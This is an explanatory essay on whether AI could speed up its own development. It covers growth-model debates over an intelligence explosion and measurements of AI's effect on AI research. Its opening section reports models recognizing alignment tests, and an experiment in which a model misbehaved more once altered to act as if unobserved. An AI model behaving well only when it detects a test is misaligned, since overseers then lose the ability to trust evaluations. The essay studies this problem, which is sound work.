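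Models can often tell when they are in a test, a newer problem that good controls don't solve. Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026), in *Measuring alignment eval tells*, used AI agents to explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the environment looked fake or the task looked like an invitation to misbehave. A model that behaved well only in alignment tests would pass them without being safe.

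Models' ability to recognize tests has already affected results. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind recounts that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 at first seemed to show no misalignment at all, but it had become much better at recognizing tests. OpenAI also reports that test awareness has influenced evaluations of current models. The UK AI Security Institute found that making the test environment more realistic mostly removed the clues in it, but when asked directly, models could still reliably identify alignment tests from the task itself.

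The resulting error could go in either direction. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use, which would make a rate near zero falsely reassuring. It may also treat the situation as a puzzle or a piece of fiction and behave worse, as Gemini's reasoning about the shutdown notice suggests. Behavioural tests alone are becoming weaker evidence for the claim, made by an Anthropic researcher in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, that most current language models are "pretty well aligned", though the claim may be true.

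Looking inside a model offers a partial check on whether it behaves differently when tested. Amodei describes an experiment in which Anthropic's interpretability team altered a test model's internal activity so that it acted as if nobody were evaluating it. The model then misbehaved more, which suggests that at least some of its good behaviour had depended on recognizing the test.

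## The intelligence explosion written as a growth model

Researchers can test how a language model responds to a shutdown notice, but they can't yet hand all AI research over to AI and see whether progress keeps accelerating. The case for an intelligence explosion has therefore relied more on theory. People argued about it in words for decades, and more recently they have argued about one number, which measures how much AI software improves when the research behind it doubles.

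### Hanson and Yudkowsky

In late 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the intelligence explosion at length on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to improve its own design might go from modest abilities to overwhelming ones in weeks or hours. He compared this to a chain reaction in a pile of uranium, which dies away if each splitting atom splits slightly less than one more on average, and grows if it splits slightly more than one.

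Hanson thought that progress comes mostly from many small innovations, which spread because people copy and trade them, so one project was unlikely to leave everybody else far behind. He pointed to the arrival of farming and industry, which sped up growth enormously without letting one small group take over the world. He also objected to the style of argument, because it relied on new abstractions that nobody had first tested on familiar cases.

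The uranium comparison included a threshold, but nobody had said how to measure the equivalent for AI. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky identified the central issue as the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra thinking power one gets by using thinking power to build better minds. He proposed that each side write down its assumed returns as a curve and state which historical observations would rule it out. His own forecast remained very loose. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) quotes it as an explosion lasting "months or years, or days or seconds".

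### When progress accelerates

Economists already had a suitable model, which they had built to study how research drives growth. Let *A* be the level of AI software. If *A* doubles, a company can run twice as many copies of an equally able AI system on the same computers. Let *E* be research effort. Software then improves at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = θ × *A*^φ × *E*^λ,

where θ is a constant. The exponent λ describes what happens when more researchers work at the same time. It is usually below 1, because they duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects further progress. If φ is 1, a constant number of researchers keeps software growing by the same percentage every year. If φ is below 1, good ideas get harder to find, and the same researchers produce smaller and smaller percentage gains.

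While humans do the research, *E* depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it, software that is twice as good supplies twice as many researchers, so *E* rises in proportion to *A*. Putting *A* in place of *E* makes the rate of improvement proportional to *A*^(λ + φ). Dividing by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to

*A*^(λ + φ − 1).

Growth speeds up as software improves only if that exponent is positive, so λ + φ must be greater than 1. When φ is below 1, this is the same as requiring

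*r* = λ/(1 − φ) > 1.

This *r* is the returns to research effort, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Researchers like to write the condition this way because they can estimate *r* from history. If software and research effort have both grown at steady rates, *r* is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort.

In the simplest examples, φ is 0, so *r* equals λ. Each doubling then takes 2^(1 − *r*) times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling is assumed to take a year.

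| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 5.8 years | 7.7 years |
| 1.0 | 1 | 10 years | No end |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 20 years | No end |

At 1.2, the model implies infinitely many doublings in less than eight years, while at 0.8 progress continues forever but keeps slowing. Good's sentence is again consistent with both.

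Real software can't improve without limit, so the first case would eventually end. Davidson and Houlden represent this by lowering *r* a little with each doubling until it reaches zero at a ceiling. They guess that the ceiling is between a million times and ten million billion times above the first AI able to automate AI research. Suppose it is ten billion times above, or about 33 doublings. If *r* starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after six doublings, so progress starts to slow with most of the doublings still to come.

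The value of *r* also doesn't determine how fast an explosion would happen. With λ at 0.6 and φ at 0.5, *r* is still 1.2, but each doubling takes 93% as long as the last instead of 87%, and all the doublings together take about 15 times as long as the first.

Good's feedback loop may even speed up progress less than the initial automation of research does. Davidson and Houlden imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Their median guess is that software progress would immediately become eight times faster. With their median values for the other quantities, and the ceiling at 33 doublings, their formula gives a peak rate of progress only 10% to 15% higher than the rate right after that jump.

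AI progress could therefore speed up considerably even if *r* is below 1. If software now doubles every three months, and automation makes that eight times faster, there would be about 12 doublings in the first year instead of four in the case above where *r* is 0.8. Over the full range of their assumptions, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the specific figures.

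### Estimates of *r*

The best-known recent estimates of *r* come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), writing for Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, they used the number of papers published in a field as a proxy for research effort, and the fall in the computing power needed to reach a given performance as a proxy for software progress. Their central estimates were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. An earlier study of chess programs by Ege Erdil and colleagues had put *r* below 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, looked mainly at how quickly AI becomes cheaper to run, and got a figure barely above 1.

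| Source | What it measures | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

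For reinforcement learning the range was 0.38 to 2.71. Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1, and its obvious weakness is that Ho and Whitfill counted papers on language, while language models also depend on ideas from other fields. Residual connections, for example, are a standard part of these models and owe a great deal to work on computer vision. The true *r* is higher than their estimate if the omitted research grew more slowly than the research they counted, and lower if it grew faster.

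Davidson and Houlden's figure shows how much judgement can go into such a number. They started from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. They doubled it to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more capable systems, and raised it to 4 to include improvements that developers make after the main training. Then they lowered it to 3 because the computing power for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get ever larger machines on which to find easy gains, and to 1.2 because returns would probably worsen before full automation arrived. The result is close to the starting estimate, but accepting only the upward adjustments would give 4, and accepting only the downward ones would give about 0.4.

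*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026), a review by researchers at several universities, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, treats Ho and Whitfill's estimates as preliminary evidence that an explosion is possible. Averaging over the three fields gives λ = 1.40 and 1 − φ = 1.01, so *r* is about 1.4. Each doubling of software then takes 76% as long as the last. If the first takes four and a half months, progress becomes ten times faster in about 17 months. This assumes that AI does all the research, that *r* doesn't fall and that nothing else slows progress.

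A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, and Ho and Whitfill call values above 1 unrealistic. They hope the ratio *r* is more reliable than either of its parts, but the 17-month calculation depends on the parts as well. If λ is 0.7 and *r* stays the same, the tenfold acceleration takes about 32 months. Software would also have to become about 130,000 times better by then, compared with about 360 times in the original calculation, so it is more likely to reach a limit first.

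Chan and colleagues give several reasons why the true *r* could differ from the estimates. Computing power grew rapidly over the same years as software improved, and some inventions, such as the transformer (the design behind present language models), give large gains in big training runs but fairly small ones in small runs. Estimates that attribute all of these gains to research will be too high for a period in which computing power hardly grows. The estimates could also be too low, because most leave out improvements made after the main training. Most also treat one brilliant researcher as equal to some number of mediocre ones, which may undervalue gains in ability.

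The choice of *A* raises a further problem. The argument for the feedback depends on how many AI researchers a company can run, and therefore on the cost of running a system, but most of the data are about the cost of training one. Nobody knows whether research lowers the two costs at the same rate.

The model may also fail at these speeds. Economists designed it for economies that grow by a few per cent a year. It predicts that enough researchers could make unlimited progress instantly, although experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

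### Adding computing power

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes computing power, or compute. During a fast intelligence explosion, there would be little time to build more chips. If progress needs both researchers and compute, a company could have millions of AI researchers waiting for compute.

Whether this would stop an explosion depends on how well one input can replace the other, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers' wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimizes its costs will raise its ratio of compute to researchers by σ percent. A σ above 1 means the two are good substitutes, perhaps because clever researchers can learn as much from fewer or smaller experiments. A σ below 1 means each is of limited use without the other.

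When σ is 0.5 and the two inputs have equal weight, research effort is

*E* = 1/(0.5/*K* + 0.5/*L*),

where *K* is compute and *L* is the number of researchers. With one unit of each, effort is 1. Ten units of researchers and the same compute raise it to 1.8, and a thousand raise it to 1.998. It can never reach 2.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show how this changes the condition for an explosion. If σ is above 1, the condition is still λ + φ > 1. If σ is below 1, effort has a ceiling however good the software becomes, so the feedback through AI researchers eventually stops adding anything. The growth rate can then keep rising only if φ is above 1, meaning that each discovery makes the next percentage gain easier. But in that case a fixed number of human researchers could also cause an explosion, which they find fairly implausible.

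In the borderline case, where σ is exactly 1, more researchers always help, but a fixed supply of compute reduces the benefit. The condition for an explosion becomes φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1, where γ is the weight on compute. Ho and Whitfill used OpenAI's budget to put this weight at about two thirds. That reduces *r* to about a third of its original value, and all their estimates fall below 1.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies used much more of it per employee. In the first version of the analysis, which counts raw compute, σ is estimated at 2.58, so compute and staff look like good substitutes.

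The second version counts only experiments close to the size of the largest models, on the theory that smaller ones may be misleading. The cost of such experiments has risen faster than the cost of staff, because the largest models have grown so much. Companies nonetheless spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they couldn't easily replace the experiments with people. The estimate of σ is now −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. More efficient algorithms don't solve the problem, because they also lead companies to plan more ambitious models.

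Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis in several ways.

| Data | σ for raw compute | σ for near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The second version gives a low value of σ every time, but the data it most depends on are poor. Whitfill and Wu had one report about how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024, and they assumed that every company in every year had used a third as much for research as for training. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first version's result is also uncertain, because a different way of calculating prices brings σ below 1.

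Past changes in compute per researcher give another reason to doubt that raw compute is a severe bottleneck. The ratio has changed by orders of magnitude over the years. If σ were very low, either extra compute or extra researchers should have become nearly worthless without more of the other, and this doesn't seem to have happened. The argument is weaker if the bottleneck is near-frontier experiments, because their number has changed much less. So the dispute depends on whether small experiments reliably predict what will work in large models. Chan and colleagues note that researchers already extrapolate from very small training runs for some purposes, but they think the question needs more data.

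A σ below 1 can also allow a great deal of progress before the ceiling. In Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a formula with a σ of about 0.83 implies that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times faster. This isn't an explosion in the model's sense, because the growth rate stops rising, but people trying to keep up with the results might not notice the difference.

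### Efficiency and capability

In all of these models, enough weak researchers can do the work of a strong one. Tadepalli points out that no number of first-year computer science students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The October 2026 model therefore separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks with a given amount of compute.

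An explosion requires both AI's efficiency and its capability to improve fast enough. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks that humans still have to do limit research output. Under Tadepalli's main assumption about how easily one task can substitute for another, unlimited AI labour on half of the tasks would raise output to at most six times what the human researchers could produce alone. With unlimited AI labour on 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times. If AI only becomes more capable, it can attempt more tasks, but the company can't run more AI researchers, so it has to spread the same workforce across those tasks.

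Each kind of progress has its own *r*, and both must be above 1. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22, based largely on the growing length of the software tasks that AI can complete. The estimate for efficiency, the 1.07 in the table above, comes from comparing two growth rates. AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the research staff of leading companies has grown by a factor of about 2.4. If staff had grown by a factor of 2.6 a year, the estimate would be below 1. The data for the two rates also come from different periods.

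Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times, drawing each input from its plausible range. Capability passed its test in 85% of the runs and efficiency in 56%, but both passed in only 49%. Tadepalli warns against reading that as a 49% chance of an explosion, since the result depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the runs, which is a more robust finding. Learning the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs together.

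This model leaves out compute for experiments, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. If Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right, an explosion could fail to happen even when efficiency and capability both meet the model's conditions. The model also leaves out cases that would make an explosion more likely, such as AI that takes over all research tasks or chooses research directions better than any human.

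### Thorstad's doubts about growth

Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* disputes a stronger claim than most of these models make, that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. That claim requires very fast growth to last for a long time, and fast growth often doesn't. For example, a well-known 1960 model fitted the world's population growth up to then and implied that the population would become infinite in 2026.

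Thorstad's central objection, that good ideas become harder to find, applies to computer chips as well as drugs. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, but the productivity of the research behind it fell eighteenfold. More intelligent researchers would face the same problem, because the easiest discoveries would already have been made.

The growth model already includes this effect, as a φ below 1, and an explosion can happen anyway. Since the pace held steady while productivity fell eighteenfold, research effort must have grown about eighteenfold, or slightly more than four doublings. Transistor numbers doubled about 21 times in the same period, which gives an *r* of about 5, far above the threshold. There was no explosion because chips didn't design themselves. The effort also included money for equipment as well as people. But the example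 shows that ideas can become much harder to find without ruling out an explosion. Thorstad needs the stronger premise that *r* is below 1 or soon will be.

Part of Thorstad's argument supports that premise for the long run. Thorstad notes that chipmakers have been running into limits set by heat, cost and the size of atoms, and expects any route to better AI to meet physical limits eventually. Chan and colleagues agree that *r* must eventually fall below 1, but they disagree with Thorstad about how much that matters, because they think a tenfold acceleration for a year or two would have enormous consequences even if it then died away. Davidson and Houlden likewise think that 30 years of progress won't fit into one year without a radically new approach to AI. Their forecast is compatible with much of what Thorstad says about singularities.

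Thorstad also doubts that better computing brings a proportional increase in intelligence. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. If the same is true of intelligence in general, each doubling of *A* adds one equal step. When *r* is above 1, the doublings come faster and faster, so intelligence still accelerates for a while. But a ceiling 33 doublings away would allow only 33 more steps, which may be far too few to produce a machine as far beyond humans in intelligence as humans are beyond mice. Ho and Whitfill make a related point about models that count AI researchers. They remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would probably have little effect on the world.

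The objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer. If a company can speed up nine tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Chan and colleagues say long training runs, which can take three months or more, could be such a bottleneck. Developers might avoid this by improving the same model repeatedly after its main training, or by training more efficiently, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this can go.

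Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from theory and existing records, and would now learn more from experiments. One experiment would give different groups of researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measure how much each group discovers. Another would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. The largest of these tests would cost as much as training a leading model, so only a few companies could run them.

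## Recursive self-improvement measured

Researchers have also measured parts of Good's loop with methods that require fewer resources. Most test only whether AI speeds up tasks in AI research, but a few test whether AI capabilities have begun to improve faster. Even if they have, it is hard to show that AI is the cause, and nobody has yet shown that each gain leads to a larger one, as a runaway loop would require.

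### Programmers with and without AI

Programming is a large part of AI research, and METR ran the best-known trial of whether AI speeds it up, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who had contributed to large open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers listed real tasks that needed doing, such as fixing bugs. For nearly all of the 246 tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether the programmer could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet through the code editor Cursor.

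The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had saved them 20%. Jobs actually took 19% longer when AI was available. Outside experts in economics had predicted a time saving of 39%, and those in machine learning had predicted 38%.

Earlier studies had found large gains, but some used artificial exercises and others counted lines of code, which AI can increase without getting more done. Becker and colleagues avoided both problems by using real tasks and defining each one before randomly deciding whether AI could be used. They warned against generalizing, because the projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards, and the programmers knew them very well. The result did not show that AI was useless elsewhere, or that later models would fail to help in the same setting.

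Many people remember the result without those conditions. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* recalls a study, "all over the place" the year before, in which developers who used AI tools were 20% slower than those who didn't. This version leaves out the programmers' experience and the age of the models. It also describes a comparison between two groups of developers, when the study compared the same people working with and without AI.

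METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, and published the results in February (METR 2026).

| Programmers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the same people, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new people, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

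METR concluded that AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, but it relied mainly on conversations with them and called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. Its method had stopped working because it required programmers to do some tasks without AI, which they no longer wanted to do. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. One person finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once, so they couldn't say how long any one task had taken. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made recruitment harder too.

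The missing jobs were probably the ones where AI helped most, so the true gain was probably larger than the measured one. Consistent with this, the reanalysis *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% gain overall but 12% for jobs that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

Posts about the follow-up also dropped its qualifications. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) corrects posts claiming that METR had now found an 18% boost. METR's own summary, in its *Progress Report* (2026), is also stronger than the full account. It says the new data suggest that recent models cause "material acceleration", though both ranges in the table include the possibility of no gain. The summary does explain that the method had become unreliable and probably understated the gain.

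The original trial was good evidence that AI was not yet speeding up one kind of expert programming in early 2025, but it is poor evidence about the models of late 2026. Anyone who still cites it against recursive self-improvement is making a short argument whose most important premise is out of date.

### What researchers say about their own productivity

The trial is more useful as a warning about self-reports. In July 2026, METR discussed two surveys of how much AI helps with research. Respondents estimated the gain at about 2 times in METR's own survey and about 4 times in one Anthropic published with its model Claude Mythos Preview. METR advised great caution about both.

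The Anthropic figure drew particular criticism. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asked what question people had been given and how long they had spent answering it. In a May review of one of Anthropic's earlier surveys, METR (2026) had already objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and noted that well-calibrated answers are hard to get.

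When Anthropic reported a median twofold gain for an earlier model, a participant in the forum thread *wunan's Shortform* wrote "I basically just don't believe it", citing METR's finding that people overestimate how much AI helps them. METR's trial is a reasonable basis for doubt, but it doesn't justify ignoring the surveys. Programmers in the trial thought they were working 1.25 times as fast with AI but were actually working about 0.84 times as fast, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, a reported fourfold gain would really be about 2.7-fold. They would have to overestimate by a factor of four for there to be no gain at all.

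In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that the real gain in labour productivity was about 1.6 times. Because AI progress also needs computing power, Todd reckons this would speed up progress by a factor of only about 1.2. Anthropic estimated that even a gain of 4 times would less than double the pace. Survey respondents who report a gain of "4 times" can therefore be sincere, and even correct, without AI improving four times as fast.

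Anthropic also reported that its staff were merging 8 times as much code per day as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used standard economic models to argue that this implies each researcher's output has more than doubled. Some colleagues at METR disagreed. The argument assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, an assumption that Becker and colleagues designed their trial to avoid. One reason to doubt it is that, according to one of METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code that recent AI agents wrote for a standard test, even though it passed the automatic checks.

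### A race to train a small model

METR also had AI agents work on their own on an AI research task, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which people compete to train a small language model to a set level of performance as quickly as possible. The contest is tiny by industry standards, but AI developers now widely use ideas that came from it, including a training method called Muon.

To compare agents with people, METR interviewed two frequent contributors and estimated that each 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of work. METR then started agents from a record set in March 2026, when training took about 86 seconds, and looked for the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement, which it called the agent's expenditure horizon. The agent is better value than the person only below this budget.

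METR estimated horizons between zero and $3,000 after more than $10,000 of spending. At the human rate, $3,000 buys an improvement of 1.2%, or about one second. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR ran the final programs again. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, although METR thought only about 70% of their changes were good enough for the contest's maintainer to accept.

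Even if an agent outperforms a person on a budget of $1,000, running it twice does not double the gain. According to METR, this is because agents can find only certain kinds of improvement. They find those quickly and then get stuck, while people keep making progress. The simplest growth models assume that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research, which was not true of these agents.

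This result favours the critics of the verbal argument only moderately. METR did not test people and agents working together, which is how most companies use AI, and developers have since released stronger models. 4o4-ai's *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT* summarizes further problems with the contest as evidence. For instance, the models' training data may have included useful ideas, the public record includes only successful attempts, and methods that suit a small model may not suit a large one.

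### Whether capabilities have sped up

If AI were speeding up AI research a great deal, capabilities should be improving faster than before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, looked for this in four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score;
- METR's time horizon, the length of the software tasks that models complete half the time;
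- an index of mathematics benchmarks;
- WeirdML V2, in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and checked which best predicted the later data. This guards against choosing a curve only because it fits points that are already known. The curves included a straight line and one that rises to infinity at a definite date.

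Progress on the first three measures had clearly sped up. Across them, two straight lines gave the best predictions, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as older ones. WeirdML showed no acceleration, perhaps because developers had not trained models for such restricted conditions, or because there was too little early data to detect a change.

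Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the speed-up to April 2024 on Epoch's own index, when coding agents were still weak, so AI systems doing research are unlikely to have caused it. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers is a better explanation, since the three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where such problems are plentiful. The finding contradicts the view that progress was levelling off. But it is consistent with both sides of the argument about self-improvement, because a new training method can make progress faster without making it keep accelerating.

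### Loss that fell seven times faster

A more striking change appeared in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts. If the model gave the word that actually came next a probability *p*, the loss at that point is

loss = −ln *p*,

and the pretraining loss is the average over a long text. A model that gives the right continuation a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one that gives it 100% has a loss of zero. Perplexity is another way of writing the same quantity, so researchers also call the loss log-perplexity.

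Pachocki (2026) proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies use this number to compare models and agree on safety limits. OpenAI had measured 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code that it kept out of their training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

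If a model typically gives the right continuation a probability of 60%, a year at the old rate would raise that to about 61%, and a year at the new rate to about 70%. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the resources used in training, would have suggested a slowdown.

Good's argument predicts a change of this kind, but so do several less dramatic explanations. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous forum writer gw proposes that OpenAI spent two years failing to scale up pretraining and then fixed the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If ordinary human research had piled up and OpenAI had computing power to spare, loss would have dropped quickly once the company could use both. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it the explanation to beat.

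The earlier figures support this account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the models became far more capable through later stages of training. The factor of seven is large partly because the old rate was low. If loss had fallen by 0.04 a year before the break, recent progress would be about four times as fast as before.

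Better data could also be responsible. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using every combination of methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while newer methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their experiments were far smaller than OpenAI's training runs and ended before the break, so they show only that data *can* matter this much.

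The sudden fall in 2026 may be partly due to how the data were measured. Mowshowitz reports a worry that OpenAI did not correct for a change in how its models divide text into pieces. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the graph was an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledged that its sample of code was small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the fall. The change in dividing text dates from GPT-4o, so it could more easily have distorted the slow early trend than caused a sudden fall in 2026.

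Even a real sevenfold change in loss doesn't mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that among publicly available reasoning models with equal loss, capability still rose about half as fast as it did among the best such models overall.

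Two broader indexes of capability do not show the break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesized in December that differences in how well models use longer answers might account for the mismatch.

So the loss record is consistent with both sides' explanations. If the progress comes from a backlog of human research, loss should fall more slowly once the backlog runs out, whereas if AI is speeding up its own development, loss should keep falling fast. Pachocki expects AI to contribute to a burst of advances in training methods as early as 2027, a prediction people can check.

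### Inside Anthropic

METR came closest to measuring the whole loop when it spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal records of benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times.

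They then guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, the pace would have risen from 1 to 1.2 without AI, and AI raised it the rest of the way to 2. Todd had earlier thought an unusually large increase in computing power might explain the strength of Claude Mythos. METR, which had access to the company's records, was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

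METR's estimate supports the verbal argument more than any other measurement does. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's central estimate is well above that. Its staff also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

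Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including its analysis of bottlenecks. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies gives 1.4. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

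*nostalgebraist's Shortform* proposes a simpler cause: Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced this training. Anthropic's models didn't show a similar speedup until late 2025. Few people credited AI agents with the speedup at OpenAI, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough to have caused it.

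METR accepts that causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, so the disagreement is about how much. The published scores can't settle this, because a single doubling of the pace looks the same whether it came from a new training method or from AI assistance. Later scores would be more informative, because the pace should stay at about twice the old one if the cause was a one-time improvement in training, but keep rising if AI is responsible and keeps getting better at research. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's unreleased models already fit a rising pace better, though the argument relies on a few recent models.

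The tests are also becoming less useful. Anthropic's models now score near the maximum on many benchmarks, which makes further progress hard to see. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe the abilities most relevant to AI research as increasingly hard to measure.

### Doing research and choosing it

METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Two kinds of experiment suggest what remains difficult.

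AI agents have done very well when people give them a clear problem and a score to improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026), agents at Anthropic worked on ten measurable faults in small language models, including deception and flattery. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This favours the verbal argument, because the agents had to devise methods as well as carry them out, but people had already chosen the faults and worked out how to measure them.

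Models have done much worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave them 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With 92 pairs, chance could move a score by about ten percentage points either way, so the best model may have done little better than guessing, though it probably did worse than people.

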